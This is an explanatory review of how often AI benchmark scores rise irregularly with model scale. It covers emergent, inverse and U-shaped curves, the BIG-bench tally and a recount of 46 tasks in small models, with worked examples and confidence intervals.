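# How often AI benchmark scores fail to rise smoothly as models grow

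## Scaling curves and the shapes they take

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers run benchmarks on each new model, and most scores have risen as developers built bigger models and trained them for longer. Forecasters extend this trend to models that haven't been built yet. But on some tasks the score stays flat, falls, or jumps after a long period without improvement. Several groups have tried to count how common such tasks are, and their answers differ considerably, partly because they counted different things.

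### Suites, tasks and items

Benchmarks are usually grouped into suites. Each scored test in a suite is a task, and each question in a task is an item. BIG-bench is a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks, from three-digit arithmetic to question-answering in Persian. MMLU, another widely used suite, has 57 multiple-choice tasks in subjects such as history and law.

Studies differ in what they count as one task. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plots MMLU as one average over all its tests. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses BIG-bench results on 134 tasks that divide into 313 subtasks, and treats each subtask as a task. Any reported "share of tasks" therefore depends on which unit the study chose for the denominator.

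Interpreting a score also requires knowing the chance level, which is the score that random guessing would get. This is 25% on a test with four options per item, 50% with two, and close to zero when the model has to write its own answer. A score of 27% on a four-option test shows almost no ability. Scores can also fall below chance if something about the items draws a model towards the wrong option.

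### Drawing the curve

A model family is a set of models released under one name in several sizes. OpenAI's GPT-3 family, for instance, has eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI trained each model on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

A scaling curve plots each model in a family as one point, with scale on the horizontal axis and the score on a shared task on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis is normally logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, because sizes within a family can vary widely. The largest GPT-3 model, for example, is 1,400 times the size of the smallest. Most curves have few points. Google's PaLM family came in three sizes and DeepMind's Gopher appears in four in Wei and Tay's survey, though Google's LaMDA has thirteen.

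Models in the same family may differ in more than size. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compare models that take images as well as text in *On the Limits of Scale*. They warn that members of one family may differ in training data, in the component that processes images, and in how developers tuned them after the main training. A drop in score between two sizes may therefore have little to do with size. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) were unsure in *Inverse Scaling* whether GPT-4 belongs on the same curve as its predecessors.

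### Three measures of scale

The simplest measure of a model's size is its parameter count. Developers of closed models often keep this secret, which is why Saxena and colleagues left those models out. The count is also misleading for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The largest Qwen3-VL model, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token.

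Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that went into training. A standard approximation, which Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, also use, is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the largest GPT-3 model this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³.

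Parameter count and training compute can rank the same two models differently. The LaMDA model with 262 million parameters was trained on 264 billion tokens, and the one with 453 million parameters on only 150 billion, so the model with fewer parameters used slightly more compute. If the 453-million-parameter model scored lower on some task, the curve between the two models would fall when plotted against parameters and rise when plotted against compute.

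Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the same number. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) calls pretraining loss the most widely used surrogate for scale, with lower loss corresponding to larger scale. Part of its appeal is that models with the same loss tend to get similar task scores even when they reached it with different mixes of parameters and data, although the paper stresses that this relationship is far from absolute.

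Pretraining loss has recently become a more prominent measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using it to compare models across developers. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on one fixed dataset, and Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Models therefore reach a given loss sooner, but this doesn't show whether task scores will keep following their old curves at lower losses.

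### The shapes

Researchers sort scaling curves by how the score changes as scale increases. People often confuse the last two columns. A reversal is a real fall in the score over some part of the range, even if the score later recovers.

| Shape | What the score does as scale grows | Reversal? | Changes direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Rises and stays close to a simple trend line | No | No |
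| Flat | Stays near chance level at every size | No | No |
| Emergent | Stays near chance up to some size, then rises well above it | No | No |
| Inverse | Falls over the whole range tested | Yes | No |
| U-shaped | Falls, then rises | Yes | Yes |
| Inverted-U | Rises, then falls | Yes | Yes |
| Non-monotonic | Changes direction at least once | Yes | Yes |

Testing whether scores follow a "simple trend line" requires a formula for that line. Lourie and colleagues fit the curve y = ε − k·exp(−γx), where y is the error rate and x is the pretraining loss. As loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error drops below its starting level, ε. The parameters k and γ set how far and how fast it drops.

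Multi-digit addition is a standard example of emergence. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports that GPT-3's score stays flat from 100 million parameters up to 13 billion, where it jumps. Some curves look flat only because the models tested were too small. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, neither GPT-3 nor DeepMind's Chinchilla beat chance at any size, but PaLM later did at 540 billion parameters.

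The best-known source on inverse scaling is the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One winner, NeQA, inserts "not" into ordinary questions: a beagle is *not* a type of what, dog or pigeon? Small models score near chance, while many larger ones answer as if the "not" were missing and score below chance. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, suggest that such tasks contain an easier "distractor task", which in NeQA is answering the question without its negation. Mid-sized models learn to do the distractor task, and only still larger ones learn to ignore it, which would make the scaling curve U-shaped. They call this explanation speculative.

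A curve that only falls is monotonic (specifically, monotonically decreasing) because it never changes direction. But people often use "non-monotonic" for any curve that fails to rise neatly, including inverse, flat and emergent ones. "Irregular" is a better word for that wider group. The tasks with a reversal are the non-monotonic and inverse ones, while the irregular group also includes flat and emergent curves, whose scores never drop.

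"Inverse" is also used in more than one sense. Lourie and colleagues use it in their introduction for scores that rise and then fall, and in their appendix for scores that fall throughout. Saxena and colleagues apply it to any pair of models in which the smaller one scores higher. McKenzie and colleagues dispute three of the curves that Wei and Kim's paper counts as U-shaped, because the larger PaLM models still score below the small ones. Those curves are still U-shaped by the definition in the table, which doesn't require scores to return to their starting level.

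### One task, five labels

In an invented example, models of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters from one family score 27%, 41%, 36%, 30% and 44% respectively on a four-option task. We assume for now that these scores contain no noise.

| Models tested (billions of parameters) | Scores (%) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 | 27, 41, 36, 30, 44 | Non-monotonic, with two turns |
| 3, 10, 30, 100 | 41, 36, 30, 44 | U-shaped |
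| 1, 3, 10, 30 | 27, 41, 36, 30 | Inverted-U |
| 3, 10, 30 | 41, 36, 30 | Inverse |
| 1, 10, 100 | 27, 36, 44 | Smooth |

Leaving out the smallest model gives a U-shaped curve, leaving out the largest gives an inverted U, and leaving out both gives inverse scaling. The last row is the hardest to forecast from, because a lab that tested three sizes, each ten times the previous one, would see gains of nine points and then eight, and would have no reason to suspect anything unusual between those sizes.

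When Wei, Kim and colleagues ran PaLM on the eleven prize-winning tasks, only four still showed inverse scaling. Scores on six others fell and then rose with model size, forming a U, and scores on the remaining one rose. PaLM belongs to a different family from the models tested earlier, so these results don't quite extend the original curves. The team also added a one-billion-parameter PaLM that the original PaLM paper had not used. This mattered because a U-shape is visible only if the data include a model small enough to score higher than the mid-sized ones.

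The label given to a curve can also depend on how finely the results are divided. Wu and Lo sorted MMLU's 14,042 items by difficulty and measured the probability that each of 56 models gave to the right option. With scale, performance on hard items fell and then rose, while performance on easy items rose, fell and rose again. Among smaller models the two patterns roughly cancelled, so the average over all items looked flat. Counting by task would therefore miss several reversals that appear when the items are grouped by difficulty.

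### Falling and being hard to predict

Researchers tend to conflate how often scores fall as models grow with how often the path of those scores is hard to predict.

A falling score can be easy to predict. On CountBench, which tests whether a model can count objects in a picture, the Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters score 88.4%, 84.9% and 80.5%, according to figures that Saxena and colleagues take from the developers' own report. If that trend continued, the score would drop by about another four points at the next doubling, though the curve might turn. An emergent curve, by contrast, never falls, but its flat early stretch doesn't show when the jump will come. Lourie and colleagues classify 39% of the tasks they examined as predictable, but scores don't necessarily fall on the other 61%, which include tasks whose scores rise noisily or suddenly.

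Scores on emergent tasks can still be predictable. Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict BIG-bench scores from the model family, the parameter count, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. It explained 94% of the variance in scores on emergent tasks and 95% on the rest. One emergent arithmetic task was among the five most predictable tasks. These results are weaker evidence that jumps can be forecast than they appear, because the network had usually been trained on scores for the same task with other models or other prompts, and could have learned about the jump from those. When the researchers withheld whole families and whole tasks together from training, the variance explained across all tasks fell from 95% to 86%. Predicting the scores of a model larger than any yet built is harder still.

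Both questions bear on whether small models can be used to predict how large ones will perform. Training large models is expensive, so developers want to forecast their abilities from cheaper ones, and people worried about dangerous abilities want the same forecasts. Reversals are the worst case because even the predicted direction of change can then be wrong, as McKenzie and colleagues point out. If reversals are rare, extrapolating trends from today's models seems safer, though a low rate would not by itself show that the forecasts are accurate.

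### What a prevalence figure depends on

Prevalence is the share of tasks, or of comparisons between models, that show a given shape. The figure depends first on the classification rule. If all five models are considered together, the invented task above shows a reversal, so the prevalence is one task out of one. If the models are compared in pairs, the smaller one wins in three of the ten pairs. Comparing only the smallest model with the largest shows no fall. Some rules also rely on judgement. Wei and Tay sorted BIG-bench tasks by hand for their survey, and they concede that "near-random" is partly subjective.

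The choice of tasks matters at least as much. McKenzie and colleagues picked their eleven winners from 99 contest entries because scores on them fell, so the share of falling curves among them doesn't show how common such curves are in benchmarks generally. By contrast, they describe MMLU as a suite of tasks on which people expect scores to improve with scale.

Whether a trend appears also depends on the set of models, and the range they cover matters as much as their number. Lourie and colleagues found no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, in a group of models with similar losses, but they found a clear trend in another group with a wider spread of losses.

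Noise is the fourth ingredient, and it can create apparent reversals or hide real ones. If the invented task had 100 items, the drop from 41% to 36% would be five answers, and the standard error of a score near 36% would be almost five points. Real tasks can be smaller. The logical arguments task in BIG-bench, which Wei and Tay's survey lists as emergent, has 32 items, so one changed answer moves the score by about three points.

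## The task-by-task count on BIG-bench

In an appendix to their survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues labeled the scaling curve of every task in BIG-bench. They judged that performance gets worse with scale on five of the 210 tasks, or 2.4%. That figure depends heavily on what the five tasks measure and on which curve shapes had a label, so it may not be a reliable measure of how often bigger models do worse.

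BIG-bench has 450 authors from 132 institutions. One of them writes in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) that it aimed to challenge models with problems people believed the models couldn't solve, in areas from linguistics and mathematics to common-sense reasoning. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best models of 2022 averaged less than 20 on a scale where 0 is poor performance and 100 is very good. The original BIG-bench paper counts 204 tasks, six fewer than Wei and colleagues do. He (2022) reported when the suite came out that the organisers planned to keep accepting submissions, which may explain the difference.

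The labels rest mostly on GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM, whose eight, thirteen and three sizes cover their ranges very unevenly.

### Sorting the curves by eye

Wei and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of task tend to be emergent, not how often scores fall, so they took the most care over the "emergent" label. Two of the co-authors labelled the tasks together and agreed "with confidence" on all the tasks they called emergent. The paper includes no such statement about the other labels. Because the two worked together, we also can't tell how often independent readers would have disagreed. In Wei and colleagues' view, a mechanical rule would still have required judgement, because someone would have had to choose what "near-random" means.

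Each task appears in only one list, so the PaLM list excludes tasks that first emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA. The totals below are counts of the tasks in the published lists. Wei and colleagues do not report these totals.

| Label | Tasks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises smoothly | 58 | 28% |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| Flat (no model beats chance) | 45 | 21% |
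| Above chance but unrelated to scale | 27 | 13% |
| Worse with scale | 5 | 2.4% |
| Unclassifiable | 8 | 4% |

Smooth scaling is therefore the exception on BIG-bench, occurring on little more than a quarter of tasks. But scores on most of the irregular tasks do not fall as models grow. The 67 emergent tasks (32%) and the 45 flat ones together outnumber the tasks with falling scores by 22 to 1.

In the unclassifiable group, three tasks had too few examples and three had incomplete evaluations. Arithmetic scores jumped at just one billion parameters, which fitted none of the categories. The last task is to generate text from structured data, and the annotators wrote that they were not sure why its metric was negative.

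The 210 tasks are far from a random sample. Contributors looked for problems that models would fail, which favours flat and emergent curves over smooth ones. Some tasks are also closely related: five of the 58 smooth ones are versions of a single simple arithmetic test. Treating the tasks as a random sample anyway, the five with falling scores give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 5.5% (by Wilson's method). This interval accounts only for random sampling error, so it understates how far the rate on another suite could differ.

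One could try to correct for this by reweighting the tasks by type, if each type had a typical shape. Wei and colleagues looked for such a pattern in the keywords that contributors had attached to their tasks. Visual reasoning had the largest share of flat curves, 8 of 13, which makes sense for models that read only text. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively few emergent tasks, although some of the first known examples of emergence were in arithmetic. Overall they found no clear trend in which types are emergent. The BIG-bench organisers did see one, according to *Artificial Scientific Discovery*: tasks that draw on knowledge improved gradually, while tasks with several steps or brittle metrics jumped. (How far the choice of metric creates the jumps is a separate dispute.)

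### What the five falling tasks measure

Four of the five falling tasks measure social bias. BIG-bench's task list describes *bbq lite* as questions that probe social biases, *bias from probabilities* as questions that measure bias by varying the target attributes, and *diverse social bias* as a gender fairness test. The fourth, *unqover*, has the same name as a 2020 bias dataset that systems-analysis.ru's *BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering)* mentions as a forerunner of BBQ. The fifth task, *movie recommendation*, tests whether a model can pick films similar to those on a given list.

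If larger models score worse on a bias test, they presumably give more biased answers. That could matter a lot to users, but it doesn't show that larger models have lost an ability that smaller ones have.

Oddly, scores on *bbq lite* fall as models grow, while scores on the very similar *bbq lite json* rise smoothly. Both tasks derive from BBQ (Parrish, Phang and colleagues, 2022), a set of questions about people in protected groups. BBQ poses its questions in two kinds of context. Ambiguous passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, while the others do. For example, an ambiguous passage might mention an old and a young job applicant, followed by a question about which of them struggles with computers. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that names the old applicant is relying on a stereotype.

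The two versions most likely score different things, with *bbq lite* reporting the amount of bias and *bbq lite json* rewarding correct answers. The task list marks *bbq lite* as programmatic, so its own code runs the test and can compute whatever score its contributors chose. *Bbq lite json* is an ordinary file of questions and answers. Ye and colleagues kept only tasks of this type that used one of three standard metrics, and *bbq lite json* passed their filter, with separate subtasks for ambiguous and unambiguous contexts.

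Other results fit this reading. He reported that bias on BIG-bench often rose with scale in ambiguous contexts and could fall in unambiguous ones, and Wei and colleagues cite the same finding for BBQ's ambiguous questions. In *JBBQ*, Yanaka, Han and colleagues tested Japanese models on a Japanese version of BBQ and found that those with more parameters answered more accurately but also had higher bias scores. None of these sources directly explains the two BIG-bench labels, so this reading remains an inference. If it is right, a count that scored BBQ only on accuracy would have found four falling tasks instead of five.

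### Curves that turn

The classification has no category for curves that change direction, such as U-shaped ones, so annotators had to put them in another category. A score that drops from 45% to 30% and then climbs back to 45% has almost no correlation with scale, so it would probably be counted among the 27 tasks that are above chance but unrelated to scale. A curve with a small dip followed by a large rise could be classified as smooth, or as emergent if the dip was close to chance level.

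The five falling tasks are therefore only those whose curves go down overall, and more tasks could have a reversal somewhere. If all 27 "unrelated" tasks had one, the total would be 32 of 210, or 15%. That is surely too high, because noise alone can produce a curve with no trend, and Wei and colleagues mention noise from small numbers of examples as one reason that tasks fell outside the main groups. But 15% is not a strict upper limit, since some of the smooth and emergent curves could also contain dips.

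TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, is one of the 27. Elsewhere in the survey, Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 models became more likely to mimic human falsehoods as they grew. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Gopher models stayed near chance except for the largest, which scored more than 20% above chance. These results come from other papers, not from the BIG-bench runs used to assign the label. Still, they show that performance on a benchmark can fall with scale in one model family and jump in another, which a single label per task can't record.

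### How solid the emergent labels are

In the blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei, a co-author of the survey, sorts the 67 emergent tasks by the model at which each one emerged. Fifteen emerged with the largest GPT-3 model, 8 with the largest LaMDA and 25 with the largest PaLM. For these 48 tasks (72% of the 67), the jump is a single point at the end of a family's curve, with no result from a larger model in the family to confirm it. The gap before that point is wide in two of the families, from 13 to 175 billion parameters in GPT-3 and from 62 to 540 billion in PaLM. A steady rise across that gap would look the same as a sudden jump.

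PaLM complicates the picture further, because it did better than older models of similar or larger size. Its 62-billion-parameter model beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion had not:

- **Words and figures of speech:** conceptual combinations, *disambiguation qa* (ambiguous pronouns), metaphor boolean, metaphor understanding and odd one out.
- **Puzzles:** *cryptonite* (cryptic crossword clues), emoji movie, linguistics puzzles and logic grid puzzle.
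- **Everything else:** anachronisms, *ascii word recognition* (words drawn in text characters), goal step wikihow, GRE reading comprehension and *parsinlu qa* (questions in Persian).

The PaLM model used only slightly less training compute than GPT-3 (2.9 × 10²³ operations against 3.1 × 10²³), but about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that its success may be due to better training data, with more code and more languages, and to differences in design. They add that nobody had tested these explanations separately because it would cost too much.

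For these 14 tasks, the flat part of PaLM's own curve is a single point, the 8-billion-parameter model. On three others (auto debugging, sufficient information and Persian reading comprehension), even that smallest model scored above chance, so the flat part comes entirely from other model families. These tasks count as emergent under the survey's rule, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens when a developer makes the same kind of model bigger.

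### Why 51 MMLU topics are not 51 findings

The 137 abilities in the title of Wei's post include the 67 BIG-bench tasks, 51 of MMLU's 57 topics, and 7 single tasks from other papers. The other 12 are prompting or training techniques, not benchmark tasks, and help only above a certain model size. Of the 51 MMLU topics, 7 emerged with the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 44 with the 70-billion-parameter one.

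Chinchilla has no model size between those two, so every topic where scores rose above chance anywhere in that tenfold range gets the same label. The agreement among the 44 topics is therefore partly a result of which models DeepMind happened to train.

The topics also share a multiple-choice format, and until a model can pick one of the four options, it will do badly on every topic. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested how much this matters with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They took the 500-million-parameter version, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times with different random values. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, the runs split into two clusters. Accuracy was close to zero in one cluster, because the models did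 not produce valid answers, and at least 25%, the chance level, in the other. The 1.5-billion-parameter version always ended up around chance or better.

Damaging a finished model and letting it relearn only imitates normal training, but the experiment shows how one skill, answering in the right format, can determine the score on every topic at once. If a larger model picks up that skill, dozens of topics can pass the threshold together, and counting them separately would count the same finding dozens of times.

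Wei and colleagues did find differences between the MMLU topics, though. Humanities and social science gained the most between the second-largest and largest models of Gopher and Chinchilla, and science and mathematics gained the least. There is also no agreement on how many entries MMLU should have. The survey's table of emergent abilities lists it as one 57-topic average for GPT-3, as 26 topics for Gopher and as 30 for Chinchilla.

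### Scoring the shape with a formula

BIG-bench's organisers also proposed two scores that a computer can calculate for any scaling curve. *Linearity* is meant to be high when a score improves steadily with scale, and *breakthroughness* when it improves suddenly. Zhao and colleagues give the formulas. Let y₁, y₂, …, yₙ be a task's scores in order of model size. The first ingredient is the range of the scores with a sign attached:

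I = sign(position of highest score − position of lowest score) × (highest score − lowest score)

The sign is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest one does. The two scores then divide this range by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models:

L = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

B = I / √(median of the squared steps)

Suppose five models score 26, 27, 25, 28 and 62. The highest score comes after the lowest, so I = 62 − 25 = 37. The steps are 1, −2, 3 and 34, and their squares are 1, 4, 9 and 1,156. The mean of the squares is 292.5, whose square root is 17.1, so linearity is 37 / 17.1 ≈ 2.2. The median of the squares is 6.5, whose square root is 2.55, so breakthroughness is 37 / 2.55 ≈ 14.5. Breakthroughness is much higher than linearity here because the one big step inflates the mean but hardly affects the median.

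The same calculation for some other invented curves gives:

| Curve | Scores | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 26, 35, 44, 53, 62 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Sudden jump | 26, 27, 25, 28, 62 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| U-shape | 44, 35, 26, 44, 62 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Steady fall | 62, 53, 44, 35, 26 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

A steady fall gets a negative sign, but the U-shaped curve gets positive scores from both formulas, even though performance drops by 18 points before it recovers. It also comes out as slightly more linear than the sudden jump. The formulas, like the hand labels, therefore fail to identify U-shaped curves.

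Linearity also depends on how many model sizes are tested, because it can never exceed the number of steps between them. It reaches that value only if all the steps are equal. The highest possible linearity is therefore 12 for LaMDA's thirteen sizes but only 2 for PaLM's three, which makes it hard to apply one cut-off to both. Breakthroughness is undefined for the cleanest possible jump, in which a score stays at exactly zero for most sizes and then rises suddenly, because the median step is zero and the formula divides by it.

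The two methods agree where they can be compared, but that covers only three tasks, all of them prominent examples. Ye and colleagues mention that BIG-bench's organisers singled out *qa wikidata* and *linguistic mappings* for high linearity and *modified arithmetic* for high breakthroughness. Wei and colleagues labelled the first two smooth and the third emergent.

Both methods usually use one trained model per size, and a different random start might have produced a curve with a different shape. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to count from one number to another, using 250 random starts at each size. The data and training settings were the same, but the curve rose in nearly a straight line with one start and stayed low before jumping with another. These were tiny models trained on a single task, so the result may not fully carry over to a model like PaLM, which is too large to retrain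 250 times as a check.

### The flat tasks since 2022

Wei and colleagues call the 45 flat tasks candidates for future emergence, because a later model might beat chance on them. Some tasks, such as sudoku or recognising photographs encoded as text, looked out of reach for a language model in 2022, while others were more ordinary.

In the BIG-bench task *navigate*, the model reads a list of instructions, such as turning right and taking six steps, and must say whether they lead back to the starting point. Random guessing would score 50%. The largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, scored 55.3% in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022). After a short extra round of training in which it also had to fill in gaps in the text, the same model scored 67.0%. The extra training added only 0.16% to the number of training tokens and used no new data.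 With the same treatment, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM outscored the original 540-billion-parameter model, so a lack of size was evidently not what had kept the score flat.

The label also depends heavily on the cutoff used. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), which tests small models on some of the same tasks, treats scores within five points of chance as no sign of ability. PaLM's largest model, at 55.3%, had already passed that cutoff by 0.3 points.

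The extra training also made scores rise sharply at 62 billion parameters on three tasks that had emerged only with PaLM's largest model, including *crass ai*, which tests counterfactual reasoning. On *snarks*, which tests sarcasm detection, the 8-billion-parameter model with extra training beat the 62-billion-parameter model without it.

Researchers have tested some of the other flat tasks repeatedly because they belong to BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that its creators also dropped tasks with fewer than 103 examples, more than three subtasks, no human baseline or no simple metric. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists *navigate*, *tracking shuffled objects* and *web of lies* among the BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

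Models quickly caught up with human raters on most of this set. OpenAI's Codex beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks once the prompt showed it how to write out its reasoning step by step, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). This improvement came from a new prompt, not a larger model. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 later matched or beat humans on 17 tasks as well. These totals don't identify the tasks, so the six exceptions in each case could include some of the formerly flat ones.

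*Tracking shuffled objects* is still hard for small models. Several people each hold an object and swap them in pairs, and the model has to work out who ends up with what. *Don't Train It, Write It* tested Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on this task. With three objects, where chance is 33%, the model scored 38.0% (95% interval 32.2% to 44.2%) even when the prompt spelled out the procedure. The paper classes the skill as absent from that model with three, five and seven objects. A 2026 study that stopped at models of this size could still find that scores on the task stay flat as models grow.

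## The recount of 46 tasks in small language models

Lourie and colleagues based their count entirely on small models. They took benchmark results that another team had published, sorted 46 tasks by the shape of their scaling curves, and judged that scores on 18 (39%) improve predictably. The other 28 scale irregularly in various ways.

### The models behind the count

The results come from *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2025), for which Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 language models from scratch to test whether experiments that use little compute can predict how models trained with much more will perform. The models have 11, 79, 154 or 411 million parameters, or 1.4 or 6.9 billion. Each was trained on one of three public text collections (C4, RedPajama or RefinedWeb), drawn largely from the web.

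Much of the variation among the models is in how long they were trained. Gadre and colleagues trained the four smallest sizes on between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter, so 95 of the 104 models have 411 million parameters or fewer. About 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed compute budget, but developers often go far beyond that because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run. The model that used the most compute has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 900 billion tokens. Its training took about 7.6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a fortieth of the number used for the largest GPT-3 model.

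The 104 small models are in some respects better suited than those in the BIG-bench tally to testing whether scores rise smoothly with size. They share most of their design and training recipe, whereas the GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM families differ from one another in training data and design. There are also many more small models, so a bump in a curve is less likely to be due to a single model.

Lourie and colleagues plot scores against pretraining loss, not model size. Neighbouring points on a curve may therefore be a 154-million-parameter model that trained for a long time and a 411-million-parameter model that trained briefly. A falling curve means scores drop as models get better at predicting text, and the better predictors are usually, but not always, larger.

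The 46 tasks come from LLM Foundry, a software package for testing language models. Fifteen are BIG-bench tasks. The rest include BoolQ, law school admission questions and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage. HellaSwag and MMLU each count as two tasks, one with worked examples in the prompt and one without.

### The fitted curve

Lourie and colleagues fitted each task with an error curve that Gadre and colleagues had proposed for average error, y = ε − k·exp(−γx). Here y is the error rate, x is the pretraining loss, and ε is the error rate that the curve approaches at very high loss. The constants k and γ set how far and how fast the error drops.

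For models trained on C4, the best fit to average error over 17 of the tasks has ε = 0.850, k = 2.08 and γ = 0.756. Under this formula, lowering the loss from 4 to 3.5 cuts the error rate from 75% to 70%, while lowering it from 3 to 2.5 cuts the error rate from 63% to 54%. At least within this range, the same reduction in loss lowers the error rate more when the loss is already lower.

Lourie and colleagues call such scaling "linear" even though the curve bends. The curve becomes a straight line when plotted against exp(−γx) instead of x.

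The fitting procedure allowed no negative values for k or γ, so the fitted error can fall or stay level as loss improves, but it cannot rise. On a task where better models score lower, the formula's closest fit is a flat line.

The plots also show R², the share of the variation in scores that the fitted curve explains, but the category definitions set no minimum R². Setting one would also cause a problem, because on a task where every model scores close to 25%, a flat line predicts the scores very well but has an R² near zero.

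"Predictable" here means that the points lie close to a trend, whether or not anyone fitted that trend to small models and then checked it against larger ones.

### Six categories, one published count

The appendix defines the categories in words:

| Category | What the score does as loss improves | Does it rise overall? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises without too much variation around the trend | Yes |
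| Inverse | Falls | No |
| Non-monotonic | Switches between rising and falling | It depends |
| Noisy | Rises but varies greatly around the trend | Yes |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or is too noisy to show a trend | Not visibly |
| Breakthrough | Starts flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | Yes |

Only the inverse and non-monotonic categories involve reversals by definition. Larger models still tend to do better on noisy tasks, though scores on these may be hard to forecast precisely. Scores on breakthrough tasks also improve, but Lourie and colleagues count these tasks as irregular because of what they call structural breaks, points where the function that fits one part of the curve doesn't fit the next.

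The 61% of tasks that are not predictable include some that get worse, some that get better and some with no visible trend. The text of the paper doesn't give the number in each irregular category. Every category contains at least one task, so between 2 and 25 of the 46 tasks (4% to 54%) are inverse or non-monotonic. That range is too wide to be much use for estimating how often scores fall.

The paper's introduction says that phenomena like emergence or inverse scaling "can actually be quite common", but its conclusion lists non-monotonic, trendless and breakthrough scaling as common and omits inverse scaling.

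### How firm the 39% is

If the 46 tasks were a random sample of benchmarks, finding 18 predictable ones would give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 54% for the share of all benchmarks that are predictable (again by Wilson's method). Predictable tasks are a minority of this list, but the interval extends above one half, so the count is weaker evidence that they are a minority of benchmarks in general. The tasks are also not a random sample, and the same models produced all the curves, so one unusual model could distort many of them.

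The labels add uncertainty that the interval doesn't include. Lourie and colleagues deliberately chose informal definitions so that their conclusions wouldn't depend on one formula for the scaling curve. They accept that researchers might disagree about individual tasks, but reply that researchers might equally disagree about formal criteria.

This is a reasonable defence of judging by eye, but the paper reports no test of whether other readers would assign the same labels to the same plots. The boundary between predictable and noisy seems especially open to dispute, since it separates curves without "too much variation" from curves that vary "greatly". Moving five tasks from noisy to predictable would raise the predictable share to 50% (23 of 46), while moving three the other way instead would lower it to 33%.

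An earlier draft by Lourie and colleagues has the same totals and the same six categories, but explains the categories only through example plots and a short caption. It describes breakthrough tasks as those that a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) fits better. The published version adds written definitions. Several people would need to label the curves independently to find out how reproducible the 39% is.

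### Tasks that were too hard for the models

If a skill appears at around 60 billion parameters, every model up to 6.9 billion will score close to chance, and the task will count as trendless. The label is accurate for the models tested, but it is little evidence of how larger models would score.

At least one of the 46 tasks probably fits this description. In the BIG-bench tally, *conceptual combinations* emerged only with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which is nine times the size of the largest of the 104 models. The task also has only 103 items, so any small differences between models would be hard to see.

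For their main analysis, Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored ten percentage points above chance, to measure "signal, not noise". This left 17 tasks and excluded 29, including MMLU, where their models scored close to chance. They predicted the average error on the 17 tasks closely, but error on individual tasks was much harder to predict.

Lourie and colleagues restored the excluded tasks and counted all 46. Their count is a reasonable estimate of how often a developer with small models will see a clean trend on a standard list of benchmarks. It is a less reliable estimate of how often scaling itself is irregular, because more than half of the tasks had failed a basic test of whether small models could do them at all.

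Lourie and colleagues classify the curve for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, as non-monotonic, although it is one of the 17 tasks that passed this filter. So at most 16 of the 17 are among the 18 tasks they call predictable, and at least two predictable tasks come from the 29 that the filter removed. Evidently a task can show a clean trend even when small models barely beat chance on it, so not all 29 are uninformative. The text doesn't include a breakdown of the remaining labels by group, so the predictable share among the 17 could be as high as 94% or much lower.

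### The same tasks in a second project

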